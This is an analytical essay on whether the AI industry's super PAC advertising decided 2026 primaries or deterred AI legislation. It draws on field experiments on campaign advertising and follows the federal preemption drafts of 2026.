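By early July 2026, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 completed primaries. Some of those 25 would have won anyway, and unless one knows how many, the record is weak evidence that the advertising worked.

### The win rate

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 22 of the 26 were strong favorites, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and that the other four each had a 60 percent chance. Even if the advertising had no effect, the 26 would win an average of 23.7 races, and they would win 25 or 26 about 29 percent of the time.

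If the advertising instead worked very well and raised the four weaker candidates' chances from 60 to 80 percent, the expected total would be 24.5 wins, less than one win higher. The chance of exactly 25 wins is 22 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second. The network's record is therefore only very weak evidence that its advertising helped.

Nobody knows the candidates' real chances, but the example is plausible. Most of the network's Democrats were incumbents, many of its Republicans had Trump's endorsement, and it often waited for a first round of voting before spending anything.

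Public First had nearly the same record as Leading the Future. CNBC found that it had backed candidates in 11 races by July and lost only in Manhattan. The two networks disagree about preemption, so their similar win rates are not evidence that voters share either network's views.

Fairshake's 92 percent success rate in 2026 came mostly from races in which its candidate was the favorite. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than would be expected by chance. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost, according to White.

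The cryptocurrency groups did better in primaries than in general elections. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four. This fits the theory that advertising works better when all the candidates belong to the same party. But the groups may have been better at picking winners in primaries, and Fairshake supported Republicans in all three races it lost, in a November that was terrible for the party. Studies that compare voters who did and didn't receive advertising avoid these problems.

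### Research on campaign advertising

In the best of these studies, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments and added nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's share of the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation was that voters know which party each candidate belongs to, and by the fall they have already heard most of what they care to remember. Contact several months earlier changed some minds, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

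Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls or visits. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the effect of television advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence. Television advertising seems to matter somewhat more in House races than in presidential ones, because voters know less about the candidates. Even in House races, 100 extra broadcasts gain a candidate only a little under a tenth of a percentage point in a general election.

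Kalla and Broockman expected larger effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party, and found an average of 4.5 points. The confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, though they called the effect clear. The average rests on only seven estimates, none of them for television. Three come from a single study of phone calls and visits and lie between 18 and 42 points, far more than a campaign could expect to achieve across a whole district. The two most precise estimates are much smaller, at 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for recorded phone calls.

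One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggests that persuasion may last longer in a primary. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, doorstep conversations six weeks before the vote raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. Because these conversations are very different from 30-second advertisements, the experiment is better evidence about primary voters than about the effects of television advertising.

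The best-known experiment with television advertising took place in Texas in January 2006, early in Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) covers about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The researchers randomly chose when the television advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets and how many would run, then polled voters every day. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The following week, the effect was close to zero (−0.17 points). Radio had no significant effect.

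Perry's main advertisement showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while he talked about his pride in Texas. It was about as general as the biographical advertisements that American Mission ran for its candidates. But nearly every Texas voter already had an opinion of Perry, the governor. An advertisement might help an unknown congressional candidate more, since it could be the first thing a voter learns about the candidate.

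An effect that fades within a week can still decide an election if the advertisements run until the vote. Advertisements that run only months earlier, such as the first ones against Alex Bores, are less likely to affect the result.

The closest evidence on television advertising in primaries comes from presidential campaigns. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, used surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016. Campaigns advertise most where they are already strong or especially need votes, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To avoid this problem, Bird and Peress studied people who saw advertisements aimed at voters in a neighboring state. Television markets often cross state lines, so a campaign advertising in a state that is about to vote also reaches people in a state whose primary is weeks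 away.

They found that showing everyone about ten more positive advertisements raised a candidate's share of the vote by 1.7 to 3.0 points in an evenly matched two-person race. Most of the presidential candidates they studied bought less advertising than that.

| Setting | What voters received | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| General elections, last two months | Mostly mail, calls and visits | +0.1 points |
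| Primaries | Mail, calls and visits | +4.5 points, very uncertain |
| Texas, 2006, same week | Television advertisements | +4.7 points |
| Texas, 2006, a week later | Television advertisements | −0.2 points |
| Presidential primaries, two even candidates | About ten more positive television advertisements each | +1.7 to +3.0 points |

Bird and Peress also found that negative advertisements generally helped the candidate who ran them more than positive ones did. Only candidates who were high in the polls lost support when attacked, and weaker candidates usually gained it. Voters in a crowded race don't want to waste their vote, and an attack is a sign that someone considers the target a serious contender.

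In the paper's model, a leading candidate who is attacked loses ground because the attacker gains more from the advertisement than the target does. Think Big wasn't a candidate, so no rival in Manhattan received that gain directly. This somewhat supports the claim that the attacks helped Bores while he was still low in the polls. The claim is less convincing for the last month, when he was one of the leaders and Think Big spent more than half of its money.

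All these estimates measure the effect of one side advertising more while nothing else changes, but in a real campaign opponents respond. Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, built a model of House elections that includes this response. In the model, candidates choose their positions and decide whether to run, groups decide whether to enter the primary and how much to spend, and then the groups decide again for the general election. Each additional dollar a group spends has a smaller effect than the last.

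Cox fitted the model to real elections and found that super PACs had changed results only slightly, because both parties use them and the effects largely cancel out. But when he simulated a ban on one party's super PACs, the results were lopsided. A group's spending should therefore have more effect when no one spends against it, and outside New York, the rival AI network seldom advertised in the same races as Leading the Future.

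*Congressional Primaries* (West 2016) also offers some direct evidence that outside groups matter in primaries. Using three decades of campaign finance data, it found that ideological groups had a discernible effect on the results. However, spending records can't easily separate a group's influence from its skill at choosing candidates. The groups in the study also often tried to replace moderate incumbents, whereas Leading the Future mostly defended Democratic incumbents and helped Republicans win open seats.

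### What half a million dollars could do

American Mission, for example, spent $509,067 supporting Laurie Buckhout. To decide her primary, the advertisements had to persuade about 2.5 percent of the voters to choose her over her closest rival. That is within Bird and Peress's range of 1.7 to 3.0 points, above Kalla and Broockman's precise estimates for mail and recorded calls, and below their average for all contact in primaries.

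Prices from the Texas experiment suggest that American Mission could have afforded ten advertisements for each voter. A week of television at the highest volume in that experiment cost about $3 million statewide, or roughly $94,000 for each of the 32 congressional districts Texas then had. At that price, American Mission could have paid for more than five weeks, and it had just under three weeks to advertise. Advertising costs more than it did in 2006, and television stations reach many people outside the district, but even at three times the price, the money would have covered almost two weeks.

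Half a million dollars was probably enough for a serious television campaign in one district, if that is how American Mission spent it.

House candidates get far less news coverage than presidential candidates, so the same number of advertisements might persuade more people in a House race. But Buckhout was already known and had advertisements of her own, and more advertisements with a similar message would probably have had less effect than the first ones. And if the effects faded as quickly as they did in Texas, people who voted on March 3 may have forgotten American Mission's first week of advertising.

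Buckhout may therefore have won because of the advertisements, but the research is equally consistent with an effect half as large, in which case she would have won without them.

The advertising is much less likely to have decided races won by large margins. It would have had to persuade about 15 percent of voters to switch to account for Aaron Flint's 30-point victory in Montana, more than three times the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries. At most a few of the network's 25 victories were close enough for its money to have decided them.

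The network bought similar packages of advertising for many candidates, and it could have measured their effect directly by randomly varying the starting dates between media markets, as Perry's campaign did. This would have cost little. But a group that mainly wants members of Congress to remember its help has little need to know how many votes its advertisements changed.

### Whether the attacks frightened lawmakers

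The advertisements could also have affected AI laws without deciding any election. Michigan Public reported before the New York primary that Molly White expected the winning side to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." According to this argument, politicians who saw what happened to Bores decided not to sponsor strict AI bills because they expected the same treatment.

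The national press covered the attacks for months, so politicians could see them. They also had to believe that the attacks hurt Bores. A cautious legislator might not care why Bores lost, only that the sponsor of a well-known AI law had faced $8 million in attacks and lost. A more ambitious one could notice that he had gained a national reputation and nearly won. Bores told Jenkins the race showed that AI, which people had seen as a minor issue, was "actually at the forefront" of politics.

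The argument's weakest assumption is that other legislators would expect the same treatment. States introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), but by December 2026 the network's federal super PACs had paid for advertisements against only one person. The money the lead committee had left at the end of June would have paid for fewer than four more campaigns on that scale.

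Most sponsors of state AI bills also weren't running for Congress, and the network spent most of its money on congressional races. In state elections, it mainly supported candidates. Jenkins reported that it had endorsed 18 Republican state legislators by August, and Zac Moffatt spoke of states' "critical role in getting this right."

A small risk can change someone's behavior if the possible loss is large enough. Such a risk would matter most to legislators who hoped to run for Congress, and they are often the ones ambitious enough to write major bills. But sponsoring an AI bill had benefits too. Most voters wanted rules for AI, and Public First was ready to spend millions on candidates who supported such rules. In July its nonprofit announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI safeguards.

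Cox's model is the best academic support for the deterrence argument. In the model, super PACs on the opposing side push incumbents, especially Democrats, toward more moderate positions. No one has to threaten them explicitly, because candidates know who the donors are and can guess what they want. But the model measures a politician's general position between left and right and describes pressure from the other party, whereas in Manhattan a group tried to punish a Democrat in a Democratic primary over a single issue.

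Cryptocurrency is a more direct precedent. CNBC reported that after Fairshake's 2024 campaign, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, and made progress on another bill the industry wanted. This doesn't prove that fear produced the votes, since Trump and many members of Congress already supported the industry, but it's a good reason not to dismiss the argument. White also attributed much of these super PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear.

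### What lawmakers did in 2026

Illinois offers the clearest evidence that the advertisements did not deter legislators from regulating AI. Its legislature passed a fairly strong AI safety bill the same spring that Think Big advertised in two congressional primaries there. Those advertisements did not attack any candidate, so they may not have frightened legislators. But Illinois legislators also knew about the attacks on Bores, and those attacks did not stop the bill.

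New York fits the argument better. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a weaker RAISE Act a month after the network named Bores as its target, so the campaign may have influenced her. But she had her own objections to the bill. Even if the network frightened her, New York still enacted one of the few state laws on the most powerful AI models.

In Florida, an "AI bill of rights" proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis failed in 2026. The network had pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds succeed DeSantis, yet Donalds signaled support for the proposal, Jenkins reported. Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. The network may have expected him to be friendly on other questions, or simply wanted to be on good terms with the likely winner. Its support didn't prevent him from moving away from its main goal.

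Congress became more interested in AI laws during the campaign. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Two days later, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, though they might not do so quickly. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills as people became worried about powerful models such as Mythos and Claude Fable. Some of the bills favored the industry, so their number alone doesn't measure defiance of it, but lawmakers were clearly still willing to take up the subject.

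Some candidates campaigned partly against the technology industry. Will Lawrence, a Democrat, ran on holding AI companies accountable and won Michigan's 7th District from Tom Barrett, a Republican who had voted to stop states from regulating AI. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the network had endorsed in April, lost his seat to a progressive. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* presents both results as part of a popular uprising against the industry.

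That article is by two leaders of Make the Road Action, a group that campaigned in Lawrence's area, and it wrongly calls Greg Brockman OpenAI's chief executive. The national swing toward Democrats may explain Lawrence's victory without AI playing any part. It can't explain why Gomez lost to someone on his left, but the network had reported no spending for him by late June, so his defeat was a weak test of its advertising. Both cases do show that candidates could run against the industry and win.

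Successful deterrence is hard to detect in this evidence, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill seldom announces it, and the total number of bills can rise while some legislators hold back. A better test would be whether legislators who were planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025 than similar colleagues who weren't. The 2026 record rules out only the strong claim that the attack on Bores stopped legislators from regulating AI. The attack may well have made some of them more careful about what they proposed.

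### Preemption from March to December 2026

In March 2026, a month after the advertisements for Buckhout, the White House published its framework for AI legislation, which called for preemption. The administration also offered federal rules on online safety in exchange for preemption. It still had no deal by early July, The Next Web reported.

The most detailed attempt came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. Two more members from each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

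In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Both thresholds are close to those in New York's amended RAISE Act, but the penalties were much higher, at up to $1 million per day of violation. The largest AI companies would also need an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

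Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Carson, speaking as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn existing state standards from a minimum into a limit. Political advertising from the side that favors stronger rules also failed to deter a lawmaker. Carson's group had begun advertising in Massachusetts that week to urge Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws, but she released the draft anyway.

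Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Obernolte and Trahan had presented it for discussion and planned to revise it before introducing a bill.

Two of the draft's six sponsors had the network's support. American Mission had reported spending for Obernolte by the end of June, and the network had endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, in April. Obernolte chaired a House subcommittee on research and technology, and people in Washington had long expected the draft. The network more likely supported him because of his views than changed his views by supporting him. An endorsement two months before the release is also a poor explanation for Subramanyam's decision to sponsor the draft.

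By July the party leaders had barely changed their positions. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, said that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing." That left room for a compromise, but Democrats preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lieu pointed out that many of them had recently supported a children's online safety bill that treated federal privacy standards as such a minimum.

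The next major draft came from the Senate. In September, negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

| Proposal | State AI laws | New federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| House budget clause, May 2025 | Most suspended for ten years | None |
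| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models overridden for three years | Safety frameworks, audits, penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models |

Supporters of preemption offered much larger concessions in 2026 than in 2025. This can count as progress for Leading the Future, because Democrats had started to sign on to bills that would override state laws. The network also says it wants a national framework with real protections. But a federal power to block models goes further than the amended RAISE Act. If the donors hoped their money would bring preemption with few concessions, these drafts were further from that goal than the 2025 proposals.

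The network probably wasn't the main cause of either change. More powerful models had given members of both parties a reason to want federal rules, and voters had become more hostile to the industry. The 99–1 vote in 2025 had also shown that preemption without a federal standard couldn't pass. These pressures would have encouraged Congress to trade state laws for federal duties even without the advertisements.

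By early December, Congress had passed neither proposal, and state AI laws remained in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differences between state laws to survive the election but thought the new Congress might pass a federal standard. Democrats would control both chambers, but with 55 Senate seats they would normally need at least five Republican votes to pass one.

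The network's candidates could have had little influence on any of this yet. Clay Fuller of Georgia entered the House after a special election in the spring, but most of the other newcomers who won with the network's support wouldn't take their seats until January 2027. Most were Republicans, so they would begin in the minority. Their votes could still matter if Democratic leaders needed Republican support for a compromise that included preemption.
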